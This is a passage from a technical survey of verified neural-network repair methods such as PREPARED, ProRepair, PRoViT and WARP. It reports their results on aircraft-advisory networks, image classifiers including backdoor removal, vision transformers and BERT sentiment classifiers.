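| SABR with verifier | 50 / 50 | 22.1 / 8.6 | 200 / 192 | 38 s / 4 min |
| STAPS with verifier | 50 / 50 | 21.9 / 8.0 | 197 / 191 | 15 s / 2 min |
| APRNN | 5 / 12 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 113 / 115 | 20 s / 7 min |

Among the methods that proved all 50 boxes, PREPARED did the least damage but also generalized the least. APRNN's low scores show that repairing a point does little for the box around it. PREPARED also removed some existing guarantees. The share of TinyImageNet test images whose label was provably correct throughout their box fell from 20.5% to 16.8%, a much larger drop than in ordinary accuracy.

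The boxes are tiny. Standard image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so a CIFAR-10 box of half a step contains no image other than the original that such a file can store. The TinyImageNet boxes allow each value to move one step up or down.

Both networks were also unusually easy to bound, because the developers of SABR had trained them for provable robustness. *SoK* (2020), a survey of robustness proofs, reports that on networks trained with interval bounds, simple interval propagation comes close to the best linear relaxations. On other networks the gap can be wide. According to the survey, even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately usually proves robustness only for changes 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those a complete verifier can handle.

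The bounds also get looser with depth. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) shows that the error in the output bounds grows exponentially with the errors introduced at individual units. This may be why PREPARED's best image repairs edited only the last layer, although Tao and Thakur tried going as far back as the fifth from last. When only the last layer is edited, the frozen layers get DeepPoly's sloping bounds, and the cruder ranges apply only once, where the edited layer begins.

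### A physics model

PREPARED can also serve as the last step of ordinary training. Tao and Thakur trained a small convolutional network to imitate a numerical model of hot rock rising through the Earth's mantle, using data from 150 time steps on a 31×31 grid. The flow has to conserve mass, and nothing may cross the outer boundary. After training the network by gradient descent, they edited its last three layers to enforce both constraints over the continuous region formed by all blends of the training inputs.

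| Method | Prediction error | Mass error | Boundary error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.26% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.59 | 395 s |
| DL2 | 1.59% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.08 | 14,674 s |
| Gradient descent, then APRNN | 0.50% | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 570 s |
| Gradient descent, then PREPARED | 0.50% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 684 s |

On the test data, the edit reduced the mass error to that of the numerical model but nearly doubled the prediction error. The boundary error fell by a factor of more than two million, though it remained far above the numerical model's 1.7 × 10⁻¹².

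Exact equations are hard to reconcile with PREPARED's output bounds. If each output may lie anywhere in its own range, an equation between outputs can hold throughout only if every range shrinks to a single value. Tao and Thakur don't explain how they dealt with this, and their experiments are hard to repeat because intellectual property restrictions prevent them from releasing their code. Their later method, ProGrad, enforces gradient constraints, which can encode other kinds of physical laws.

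### Sentiment classifiers

The largest step towards language models was an edit of a BERT transformer that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative. A transformer turns each word into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through its attention layers. The edited network has 12 layers and comes from the work on DeepT, a verifier for transformers that *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced. Tao and Thakur don't give its parameter count. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained 12-layer networks for similar tests in *GaLileo*, and the dimensions they list imply roughly 1 to 14 million weights, not counting the embeddings. The standard BERT model has about 110 million parameters.

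The specification requires each listed sentence's label to stay correct when the words are fixed and the numbers in their embeddings change by up to ε, which was 0.0001 in one experiment and 0.0005 in the other. The paper doesn't specify whether one word's embedding changes or all of them do. PREPARED edited only the final layer, and DeepT computed bounds on the values that reach it.

| | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.0005 |
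|---|---|---|
| Sentences listed | 66 | 26 |
| Proved before the edit | 60 | 24 or 25 |
| Proved after PREPARED | 66 | 26 |
| Proved after DL2 with verifier | 52 | 23 |
| Proved after APRNN | 61 | 23 |
| Accuracy after PREPARED (originally 84.07%) | 83.52% | 82.42% |
| Time, PREPARED | 16 min | 5 min |

PREPARED was the only method to prove every sentence, but nearly all of them had already been proved before the edits. The edits added proofs for six sentences in the first experiment and one or two in the second, where the paper's text and results table disagree on whether 24 or 25 sentences were already proved. Some of these sentences may not have been faults, because DeepT is incomplete and can fail to prove a robust sentence. In that case, PREPARED changes a correct network only to make the proof succeed.

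The second experiment had fewer sentences but three times the drawdown, 1.65 points against 0.55. Bounds that loosen as ε grows could explain the increase, but so could the stricter requirement that a larger region imposes, or the different sentences.

The listed sentences were the only ones in the validation set that DeepT could handle at each ε, so the verifier limited the experiment before any editing began. Zhang and colleagues measured how large a change verifiers can handle on the same collection of reviews. With three layers, the verifiers could prove that the label stayed the same when each number in one word's embedding changed by up to a limit of 0.023 to 0.034. With 12 layers, the limit was between 0.0005 and 0.0011. Part of this drop is due to the verifiers, since a variant of GaLileo could handle changes three times as large as DeepT could on a 12-layer network trained on restaurant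 and business reviews.

It isn't clear that boxes this small contain any real rewording. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that regions around embeddings can represent only word substitutions, not insertions, deletions or swaps. Even for substitutions, another word's embedding would have to lie inside the box, and Tao and Thakur don't report whether any does. *NLP verification towards a general methodology for certifying robustness* calls the mismatch between regions of vectors and the meaning of sentences the embedding gap. DeepT can also verify a sentence against replacement of its words by listed synonyms, according to its code release, eth-sri's *DeepT*, but the edits didn't use that specification.

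Extending PREPARED into the attention layers would require new mathematics. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers, q and k, that both depend on the input. A common bound, which Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, take as their starting point, is

q·k ≤ k_max·q + q_min·k − q_min·k_max.

This is linear in q and k if q_min and k_max are known numbers. But if the weights that produce q and k are unknown, these limits are too, and every term on the right is a product of unknowns.

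Liu and colleagues combine this bound with a second one that is tighter elsewhere, and they prove larger changes than the earlier method on most of 1,400 tasks. They still describe transformer verification as at a very early stage, and their largest test network is TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. PREPARED accepts limits from any sound verifier, so a tighter verifier could narrow the ranges that reach the edited layer without any change to the LP. The ranges would still omit how the hidden values depend on one another, and that omission tripled the size of the repair in the worked example.

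## Alternating repair and verification

An LP finds new weights and proves them correct in one step, so it can only make changes that linear constraints can describe. Other methods separate the two tasks. Gradient descent changes the weights, as in ordinary training, and a verifier checks the result. If the check fails, its outcome guides the next round of changes, and the method accepts a network only when the proof succeeds. Since the proof concerns only the finished network, gradient descent can change any or all of the layers. However, the loop may never produce a network that passes.

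In the worked example, two rounds are enough. Suppose the verifier first reports the fault at x = 2. An LP computes the smallest correction, which lowers v1 to 0.9. The verifier then finds an output of 0.9 at x = 1. The LP computes the smallest correction for both inputs, which lowers v1 to 0.8, and the verifier accepts the network. This is the exact repair, found from two inputs without listing the linear regions. Goldberger and colleagues' attempt on ACAS Xu used the same kind of loop, with a solver making the corrections.

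### Training on bounds or on counterexamples

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) builds the verifier into the training loss. At each step it computes output bounds over the whole specified region and measures how far the worst output within those bounds is from an allowed one. Gradient descent reduces this distance along with the ordinary training error. When the distance reaches zero, the bounds themselves prove the property.

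Loose bounds would push the weights further than necessary, so ART also splits the region during training. In the paper's example, a small network decides whether a car should report or ignore an object, and it must report anything ahead that is stationary or approaching. Interval bounds over the whole region allow the score for "ignore" to exceed the score for "report" by up to 11.875. Halving both input ranges gives four pieces, and the largest excess allowed in any of them is 9.125, so part of the original figure came from loose bounds. Training reduced the allowed excess to zero after 11 steps, with the region split into 76 pieces.

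With DeepPoly's sloping bounds, ART made all 36 unsafe ACAS Xu networks provably safe, taking an average of 69 seconds each. The original training data isn't public, so Lin and colleagues used the original networks to label random inputs. The new networks gave the same advisory as the originals on 96.1% of test inputs on average, and on 90.4% in the worst case. Some of those disagreements could be corrections, but agreement averaged only 96.25% on nine networks that were already safe, so most are probably errors. On a second task, predicting whether two vehicles will collide, training stalled with 481 of 500 properties proved, up from 328, and accuracy fell from 99.87% to 96.83%.

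*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) trains on individual counterexamples instead. It turns the specification into a score that is negative wherever the network violates it, and a general-purpose optimiser searches the region for the lowest score. Training then resumes with a penalty for each counterexample found, and the penalty doubles for any that persist. The verifier runs only when the search finds no counterexample. If the verifier finds one, the loop continues.

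With a limit of three hours per network, SpecRepair repaired 28 of 36 ACAS Xu cases. Six ran out of time, and in two the verifier's result was inconclusive. The median repaired network agreed with the original on 99.5% of inputs, and the median time was under ten minutes. All 28 successes were for property 2. The three cases with other properties all failed, including one that combined five of them. This fits an earlier test by Lin and colleagues, who trained eight ACAS Xu networks on counterexamples from a verifier and couldn't enforce the properties in most cases.

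SpecRepair also made a digit classifier robust around a single image in each of 100 attempts, with accuracy falling from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%. On a small network for colour photographs, it succeeded 88 times out of 100 and typically took over an hour.

### ProRepair: moving features into a safe box

Ma and colleagues' tool, ProRepair, also trains on counterexamples, but it first works out what their hidden values should be. It divides the network at a hidden layer. The early part turns an input into hidden values, called features, and the late part turns the features into outputs. PRDNN and APRNN usually edit layers near the output. ProRepair freezes the late part and edits the early part, so the rule that assigns labels to features doesn't change. In one case study, APRNN's edit of the late layers reduced accuracy by nearly 40%, compared with 1.5% for ProRepair.

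For each faulty input, ProRepair searches for a small box of features that provably lead to a correct output. The first box is centred on the input's current features and extends 0.1 in every direction (0.5 for larger networks). For each required inequality, the verifier auto-LiRPA computes a linear lower bound that holds throughout the box. If no bound falls below zero anywhere in the box, every point in it gives a correct output. Otherwise, ProRepair moves the centre to the corner of the box where the sum of the failing bounds is highest, then runs the check again. The signs of the coefficients determine this corner, so finding it doesn't require a solver.

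In the worked example's network, the hidden values at x = 2 are 2 and 1. The output is their difference, which must be at most 0.8.

| Centre of the box | Largest output in the box | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2 | no |
| (1.9, 1.1) | 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 | no |
| (1.8, 1.2) | 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.8 | yes |

Gradient descent then changes the early layers to move the features towards the centre of the box. Each faulty input has its own box, and training minimises the average distance to the centres. Ma and colleagues prove that an input's output is correct once its features are within the box's radius (0.1, for example) of the centre. They aim for the centre because the distance to the nearest point of the box shrinks to zero at the surface, so training could stall just outside. Training stops as soon as all the listed inputs have correct outputs, which can happen before their features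 reach the boxes.

The box also seems to help with inputs outside the repair set. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a single target point found by gradient descent, accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed high, but the repairs generalized less well, probably because a point on the edge of the safe set leaves no room for similar inputs with slightly different features.

This approach doesn't rely on activation patterns, so the activation function doesn't have to be piecewise linear. APRNN's repair of a digit classifier with GELU lowered its accuracy by 42 points. ProRepair lowered accuracy by less than two points on two image classifiers with GELU, although it was repairing a different kind of fault.

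### From one input to a region

A region contains infinitely many inputs, so ProRepair repairs a bad one, checks the whole region and repeats. The specification must consist of boxes. For each box, the steps are:

1. Compute linear lower bounds on the required inequalities over the whole box, this time for the entire network.
2. Take the input at which the bounds that may fail are lowest in total, and run the network on it.
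3. If the output is wrong, add the input to the repair set and move its features as described above.
4. Recompute the bounds. If they now prove every inequality on every box, return the network.
5. Otherwise cut each unproved box in half and go back to the repair step.

Step 2 picks the input with the worst bounds, which may not be the input on which the network does worst. If the bounds are loose, the network's output on that input may be correct, and the round yields nothing to repair. Cutting the box tightens the bounds, so later rounds are more likely to find a real fault.

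Cutting all n input dimensions at once would produce 2ⁿ pieces, so ProRepair cuts only one. It multiplies the width of each input's range by the total steepness of the failing bounds in that direction, and cuts the dimension with the largest product. ART and the patch method of Chi and colleagues use nearly the same rule. On the ACAS Xu networks, ProRepair repaired all 36 with its rule and needed 150 steps on average. When it cut the widest range instead, it repaired 34 and needed 358 steps.

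### Soundness without a promise of success

Ma and colleagues prove that ProRepair is sound, meaning that it returns a network only if that network satisfies the whole specification. This holds because the final bounds are non-negative on every piece, the true values can't be lower than the bounds, and the pieces together cover the original region.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that ProRepair will find a repair. ProRepair reports failure if it finds no safe box of features, if gradient descent runs out of steps, or if the region is split into more than 10,000 pieces. None of these failures proves that no repair exists, whereas an infeasible LP in PRDNN proves that no repair is possible by changing the edited layer of the decoupled network.

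Alternating repair and verification is not guaranteed to end, even if every correction is optimal and the verifier always returns the worst violation. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that this idealised loop ends for linear models and single ReLU units, because the worst input is then always one of the region's finitely many corners. It also gives an example of a network with an unbounded input region on which the loop can run forever. For ordinary networks on bounded regions, the case that matters here, the paper could not prove either that the loop always ends or that it can run forever.

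Even for a model with a single parameter, the choice of counterexample can determine whether the repair finishes. Suppose the model outputs θ − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and θ starts at 0. The worst input is x = 1, so correcting it sets θ = 1 and finishes the repair. But a verifier that stops at the first violation it finds could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. If each correction raises θ only enough to fix the latest input, θ never gets past 1/2 and the repair never finishes.

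Such bad luck seems rare in practice. Boetius and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier on ACAS Xu networks and a digit classifier. Repairs with the worst counterexamples usually took fewer rounds, but finding those counterexamples took so long that the early-stopping verifier was faster overall in most cases. A positive answer to the open question wouldn't necessarily apply to ProRepair, which uses neither optimal corrections nor true worst inputs.

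A repair loop can be guaranteed to terminate if it searches a finite set of repairs. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) proves this for controllers, which repeatedly choose an action, such as how hard a car should brake. Its controllers divide the possible situations into finitely many boxes and take one fixed action in each. When the verifier finds a path to an unsafe state, the paper's method, ReachECO, looks for a different action at that point. If the car is already too fast to stop, ReachECO goes back one time step and tries there. The procedure always ends, though sometimes without a repair. The tested controllers compile into circuits of lookup tables, so the proof doesn't apply to gradient descent on real-valued weights.

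### Removing backdoors with 50 images

An attacker who can tamper with training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the network give the attacker's chosen label to any image carrying a certain mark, the trigger. Ma and colleagues used 50 misclassified images with the trigger to repair image classifiers, requiring the correct label on each. They tested ResNet18 and VGG networks on four image datasets with three kinds of trigger. The results below are for the simplest trigger, a white square in the corner. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, accuracy on other images with the trigger, and time, in that order.

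| Network and images | Before | ProRepair | PRDNN | APRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, house numbers | 95.9 / 8.4 | 94.9 / 94.6 / 1.2 s | 94.6 / 19.5 / 68 min | 94.4 / 18.8 / 15 min |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 98.6 / 7.4 | 98.6 / 98.4 / 1.2 s | 84.6 / 23.0 / 6.4 h | 92.4 / 19.0 / 22 min |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 / 12.1 | 90.5 / 89.8 / 1.2 s | 92.4 / 36.6 / 94 min | 92.9 / 30.2 / 29 min |
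| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 76.0 / 5.5 | 73.5 / 64.3 / 1.6 s | out of memory | 73.1 / 8.1 / 15 min |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 91.5 / 12.4 | 89.7 / 87.2 / 2.3 s | 36.6 / 36.0 / 17 min | no solution |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.7 / 5.9 | 67.6 / 61.8 / 2.1 s | 16.0 / 13.3 / 3.9 h | 14.3 / 15.7 / 5 min |

ProRepair succeeded in all 24 combinations of network, images and trigger, in at most 2.3 seconds each. PRDNN needed more than 256 GB of memory in three of them, and APRNN's LP had no solution in two. Otherwise, PRDNN took from 15 minutes to over six hours, and APRNN took from two to 29 minutes. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, both reduced clean accuracy less than ProRepair did, but they left most of the backdoor in place. Ma and colleagues suspect that fixed activation patterns are the cause, because backdoored networks often show unusually high activity in a few units when the trigger is present.

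The formal guarantee covers only the 50 listed images, so it can be checked without a verifier by running the repaired network on them. Fine-tuning the network until it classified all 50 correctly would provide the same guarantee. ProRepair is distinguished in this experiment by its measured effect on other images, which varied widely. Across the 24 combinations, average accuracy on other images with the trigger rose from 6% to 73%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points. But when the trigger was a random pattern blended into the whole image, the repaired CIFAR-100 networks still misclassified more than two thirds of the triggered images.

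SEAM and I-REPAIR, two methods without guarantees, were about as fast, and Ma and colleagues gave each an extra 1% of the clean training data. They often failed even on the listed images. SEAM corrected between 12% and 98% of them, and I-REPAIR corrected between 0% and 100%.

Ma and colleagues also varied the number of listed images from 10 to 100. As the list grew, PRDNN and APRNN ran out of memory or had infeasible LPs more often, particularly on image collections with many classes, while ProRepair's clean accuracy stayed stable.

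### Four tools on corrupted digits

The most direct comparison of ProRepair with the three earlier tools uses a 6×100 digit classifier and 15 sets of digits altered by, for example, fog, blur, stripes or rotation. For each set, Ma and colleagues repaired the network on 100 misclassified images and tested it on 9,000 others. All four tools corrected all 100 images in every set. The original network had 96.29% accuracy on clean digits and 75.26% on altered ones, averaged over the 15 sets.

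| Tool | Accuracy, clean digits | Accuracy, altered digits | Generalization, points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 95.60% | 88.08% | 12.8 | 1.6 s |
| PRDNN | 93.76% | 76.71% | 1.5 | 5.1 s |
| APRNN | 93.44% | 80.25% | 5.0 | 100 s |
| REASSURE | 96.29% | 75.39% | 0.1 | 32 min |

The averages understate the differences, because the original network already classified over 90% of the images correctly in six of the sets, one of which contains unaltered digits for comparison. On foggy digits, the hardest set, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 81.9% with ProRepair, 56.2% with APRNN and 30.0% with PRDNN. It didn't change with REASSURE, whose patches correct little beyond the listed images.

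Deeper networks widened the gap in drawdown. When Ma and colleagues included two nine-layer classifiers, average drawdown was 1.8 points for ProRepair, 9.0 for APRNN and 10.4 for PRDNN. They ran all the tools themselves and tried to choose the best layer for PRDNN and APRNN, but did not test PREPARED, ART or SpecRepair.

### The 36 aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu experiment is a better test of the proofs, because the specification covers a large five-dimensional region of each network's input space. ProRepair repaired all 36 networks that Ma and colleagues tested, while APRNN repaired only eight. ProRepair took 4.4 seconds on average and at most 21 seconds.

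Some of these regions are hard to verify with the relaxation bounds that ProRepair's fast verifier uses, so ProRepair also called a complete verifier, first when the region was in 100 pieces and again each time the number doubled. In 32 of the 36 repairs, the final number of pieces lies just above 100, 200 or 400, which suggests that the complete verifier finished most of the proofs. Complete verifiers become too slow for networks much larger than the ACAS Xu ones, which have only 300 hidden units each.

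The earlier loops had also done well on these networks. ART had repaired 36 unsafe ACAS Xu networks for several properties at once, though it took about 16 times as long as ProRepair. SpecRepair's 28 successes aren't directly comparable with ProRepair's results, because the two tools enforced different versions of property 2. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues require that "clear of conflict" never be the least recommended advisory when the other aircraft is distant and slow, while Ma and colleagues require it to be the most recommended.

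A network that advised "clear of conflict" for every input would satisfy this stricter version but be useless for avoiding collisions. Only measuring the other advisories can rule this out, and Ma and colleagues report no such measurement for these networks because the original training and test data aren't public. ART's and SpecRepair's developers had worked around that problem by comparing each repaired network with the original on random inputs. The experiment therefore shows that ProRepair can find and prove repairs where APRNN fails, but not how much of the networks' other behaviour the repairs preserved.

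### More dimensions and better verifiers

For images, the specification requires the network to give the correct label while some pixel values vary. On a digit classifier with up to 16 varying pixels, ProRepair finished within a second, while APRNN can take hours. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, ProRepair still worked with well over nine varying values, the most that APRNN could handle. Ma and colleagues attempted 50 repairs for each number of varying values, allowing each value to vary by up to 2/255. They then repeated the experiment with two less precise verifiers. The table gives the number of successful repairs.

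| Values that vary | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| auto-LiRPA | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 48 | 48 | 41 | 41 |
| CROWN-Forward | 50 | 50 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Interval bounds | 49 | 46 | 39 | 22 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Repairs took about two seconds or less on average, and average accuracy after repair stayed between 76.25% and 76.28% at every size. Adding dimensions therefore didn't make the repair more damaging to accuracy, but it did make the result harder to prove. The three rows differ only in the verifier, and with interval bounds the same repair method went from 49 successes to none. Ma and colleagues conclude that the verifier fundamentally limits ProRepair, and they expect better verifiers to extend its reach. Even 160 values are only about 5% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

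They also varied all 784 pixels of a digit at once, by up to 0.001 each, and 49 of 50 repairs succeeded. Like PREPARED's CIFAR-10 boxes, these boxes extend less than one brightness step from the original image. Splitting can't do much to make larger boxes of this kind provable. If every piece keeps failing, the 10,000-piece limit allows only 13 rounds of halving, which leaves at least 771 of the 784 pixel ranges in each piece uncut.

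## Repairing transformer classifiers near the output

ProRepair can prove a property of a region only if its verifier can bound the network tightly enough there. Repairing a list of individual inputs needs no bounds, because running the network on each input gives the exact values at every layer. If the repair changes only the last layer, the layers before it can have any size and structure, including attention. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) uses this to repair image classifiers on thousands of images. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits the second-to-last layer of text classifiers, so it has to deal with one activation function between the edited weights and the scores.

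### Why the frozen layers don't matter to the solver

Let v be the list of features that the frozen layers produce for one listed input. The last layer gives label k the score w_k·v + b_k. For the correct label c to win, every other label k must satisfy

(w_c − w_k)·v + b_c − b_k > 0.

Because the features are constants, the repair constraints are linear in the unknown weights and biases. The smallest repair can therefore be found with a linear or quadratic program, depending on the norm. The size of either program depends on the number of features, labels and listed inputs. A larger frozen part of the network only slows the initial run on each input.

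This works only for inputs that are listed individually. Over a region of inputs, the features vary too, so the last-layer step in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* needs a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

Editing the last layer can't always repair the network. With 768 features, each label has 769 adjustable numbers (768 weights and a bias), so the last layer can give up to 769 inputs any scores, provided that no input's features are an affine combination of the others'. With more inputs, whether a repair exists depends on how well the frozen layers separate the labels. If one image's features are a weighted average of several other images' features, and those other images must all get the same label but the first must not get it, no edit of the last layer can succeed.

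### PRoViT's smaller linear program

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, processes them with attention, and passes a single vector of features to its last layer. The standard LP for that layer becomes too large when there are many labels. ViT-B/16, one of the networks in the experiments, has 768 features and 1,000 labels, so the LP has 769,000 unknowns. Repairing 700 images adds 700,000 constraints.

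PRoViT changes only the weights and biases of labels that occur in the repair set. All other labels keep their old scores, so one inequality per image covers them by requiring the correct label's new score to exceed the highest score in the original output. If the 700 images have 14 different labels, the LP shrinks to 10,766 unknowns and 10,500 constraints. The standard LP took almost eight hours on these images, and PRoViT's took 261 seconds. With 800 images, the standard LP ran out of memory on a machine with 384 GB, while PRoViT repaired 2,000 images in 24 minutes.

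Nawas and colleagues describe this shortcut as sufficient in practice, but it also has a solution whenever the standard LP does. Given any solution of the standard LP, one can keep its values for the labels in the repair set and add the same large constant to all of their biases. These labels then keep their order among themselves and score higher than all the others. Such a repair would be useless, since the network would assign every image to one of the repaired labels. PRoViT relies on minimising the change to avoid this.

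The smaller search space can help preserve accuracy. On a DeiT network cut down to 50 labels, with 1,200 images to repair, the standard LP lowered accuracy by 8 points and PRoViT's LP lowered it by 0.9. The standard LP lost far more accuracy even though it searches a larger set of repairs, which means its smallest change can't be bigger than PRoViT's.

### Combining fine-tuning with the solver

PRoViT has three variants. The first only solves the LP. The second fine-tunes the last layer until every listed image has the right label, which gives the same guarantee if it finishes. The third runs one round of fine-tuning and then uses the LP to correct any labels that are still wrong. The LP starts from the fine-tuned weights, so the final network combines the broader changes from fine-tuning with the solver's guarantee.

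Nawas and colleagues tested all three on two vision transformers, ViT-L/32 and DeiT, and on the convolutional networks ResNet152 and VGG19. Each repair set had 500 images per label, with fog, frost, snow or altered brightness. Each cell below gives the result for 4 labels (2,000 images), then for 20 labels (10,000 images). Drawdown (D) and generalization (G) are in percentage points.

| Network | LP: D | LP: G | Fine-tuning: D | Fine-tuning: G | Both: D | Both: G |
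|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 43.8 / 31.7 | 0.22 / 3.24 | 53.4 / 36.2 | 0.08 / 0.74 | 49.1 / 37.8 |
| DeiT | −0.01 / 0.05 | 44.8 / 31.5 | 0.28 / 4.33 | 54.3 / 35.8 | −0.01 / 0.62 | 50.0 / 37.5 |
| ResNet152 | 11.28 / 20.54 | 52.9 / 29.1 | 77.92 / 77.27 | 56.6 / 23.9 | 77.87 / 76.70 | 55.9 / 28.0 |
| VGG19 | 1.03 / 1.86 | 50.1 / 22.2 | 56.01 / 38.47 | 52.9 / 21.4 | 45.97 / 40.51 | 52.7 / 24.9 |

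The LP did almost no damage to the vision transformers, even with 10,000 images, and took less than an hour. Adding a round of fine-tuning improved generalization by about five points and kept drawdown below one point.

The 10,000 images are less varied than their number suggests, because they come from only 100 photographs, each varied by four kinds of weather or lighting, five levels of severity and five rotations. The generalization test is more demanding because it uses 45 other photographs per label. But it covers only the repaired labels, and the drawdown test uses ordinary photographs, so neither would show whether the repaired network now gives a repaired label to a foggy picture of something else.

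Fine-tuning all layers left the vision transformers with about 0.2% accuracy on ordinary images, and fine-tuning only the last layer left ResNet152 with 0.4%. A network that outputs only four labels can score at most 0.4% on a test with 1,000 equally common labels, so these networks had probably stopped predicting the other 996. Nothing in the repair sets penalized losing those labels, so fine-tuning is a weak baseline here.

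### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits vision transformers but not convolutional networks. They leave the reason to future work, suggesting only that the two architectures condense the information in an image differently before the last layer. The split is less clean than their conclusion implies, because VGG19 lost only one to two points under the LP, far more than the transformers but far less than ResNet152.

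Part of the gap may come from the test. The convolutional networks started with 7% to 12% accuracy on the images to repair, compared with 16% to 24% for the transformers, so they needed more correction. The size of the repair set also matters. Tao and colleagues had earlier used only 50 images to repair the same two convolutional networks near the output, with at most 1.3 points of drawdown.

The sign of the features could be another factor. A last-layer edit changes another image's score by Δ·v, so it does little harm if the features of ordinary images hardly overlap with the correction. In ResNet152 and VGG19, the features are never negative because they come from ReLUs, so raising a weight raises that label's score for every image in which the feature is present. A vision transformer's features can have either sign, so some of these effects can cancel. This can't be the whole explanation,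 since it applies equally to VGG19 and ResNet152.

### The cost of many labels

PRoViT's LP is small only if the repair set has few labels. With five images for each of 400 labels, the repair took 42 hours on ViT-L/32, on a machine with 1.5 TB of memory, and about 24 hours on DeiT. Drawdown was at most 0.12 points, but generalization was only five to six points. Fine-tuning the last layer repaired the same 2,000 images in under a minute and generalized twice as well, but its drawdown was more than five points.

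In *RepTran*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) compared PRoViT with their own method, which searches for better values for a few hundred weights and gives no guarantee. They applied all the methods to a feed-forward part of a vision transformer's last block, not to the layer PRoViT was designed to repair. Although no repair set had more than 56 images, PRoViT's LP exceeded a 30-minute limit in five of nine tests on a dataset with 200 labels. On average, the search method corrected 75% of unseen errors of the targeted kind and broke 1.5% of correct answers. PRoViT's combined variant corrected slightly more and broke slightly fewer, but took about 50% longer.

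### WARP: one layer further back

Text classifiers often have only two labels, which leaves little to adjust in the last layer. BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, both pass 768 features to that layer. With two labels, only the differences between the labels' weights and between their biases affect the answer, so 769 numbers have to satisfy every constraint. In their sentiment experiments, Hsu and colleagues wanted to correct the classifier's answers on over 100 texts and preserve its answers on 800 more.

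WARP edits the preceding layer, which has 768 × 768 weights. If v is now the vector that enters this layer, the network computes

h = σ(W·v + b), scores = W_c·h + b_c,

where σ is ReLU in DistilBERT and tanh in BERT, and only W changes in the repair. The gap is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, so a positive gap means a correct answer. Because of σ, the gap isn't linear in W. WARP replaces σ with its tangent at the current value of each unit, which gives

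gap(W + Δ) ≈ gap(W) + (w_c − w_k)·D·Δ·v.

Here k is the strongest wrong label, w_c and w_k are rows of W_c, and D contains the slopes of the tangents. Unlike PRDNN's similar formula, this one is accurate only for small changes, because WARP has no second copy of the weights to keep the slopes constant.

WARP also restricts Δ to the form U·B. The two columns of U are the main output directions of the current weight matrix, and the solver chooses the 2 × 768 entries of B, or 1,536 numbers. (The paper's text gives 3,072 for both WARP and LoRA, a fine-tuning method with which it compares WARP. That count fits LoRA, which trains both factors of its rank-2 change, whereas WARP computes U in advance.) In each round, WARP solves this QP:

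minimise (ρ/2)·‖B‖² + λ·(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + …) subject to
gapᵢ + aᵢ·B + ξᵢ ≥ 1 and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each text i to repair,
gapⱼ + aⱼ·B ≥ 0.3 for each text j to preserve.

The vector a lists how fast a text's gap changes with each entry of B. The variables ξ allow a repair to fall short of its target in a given round, with a penalty set by λ. The preservation constraints don't allow any shortfall, so the QP can have no solution. After each round, WARP updates W, runs the real network on the texts to repair and stops if every gap is at least 1. Otherwise it recomputes the slopes and directions and solves the next QP, for up to 300 rounds.

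An example with one weight shows why the repair takes repeated rounds. Suppose the gap is 2·tanh(w) and must reach 1. If w starts at −0.2, the gap is −0.39. A calculation using the tangent at that point raises w by 0.73, but the real gap then reaches only 0.964. A second round brings it to 0.9996. In exact arithmetic, later rounds approach 1 but never reach it, so the stopping test would depend on rounding or a small tolerance.

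If the slopes are close to zero, edits barely change the gap. So before the first QP, WARP fine-tunes the edited layer and the classifier on eight other texts for up to 30 steps, and keeps the version whose gaps respond most strongly to edits. Hsu and colleagues built the repair set from attacked texts that this version misclassified and measured general accuracy on texts that it classified correctly, so general accuracy was 100% just before the QP.

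### Results on altered texts

The attacked texts contain small changes that mislead language models but are meant to preserve the meaning. The two tasks are classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2) and deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE). Hsu and colleagues compared WARP with LoRA on the same layer and with fine-tuning the whole network.

| | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, RTE | BERT, RTE |
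|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts to repair | 108 | 105 | 47 | 50 |
| Texts to preserve | 800 | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Repaired, WARP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Repaired, LoRA | 75.9% | 91.9% | 62.7% | 45.5% |
| General accuracy, original | 98.2% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| General accuracy, WARP | 91.4% | 92.7% | 83.8% | 86.2% |
| General accuracy, LoRA | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
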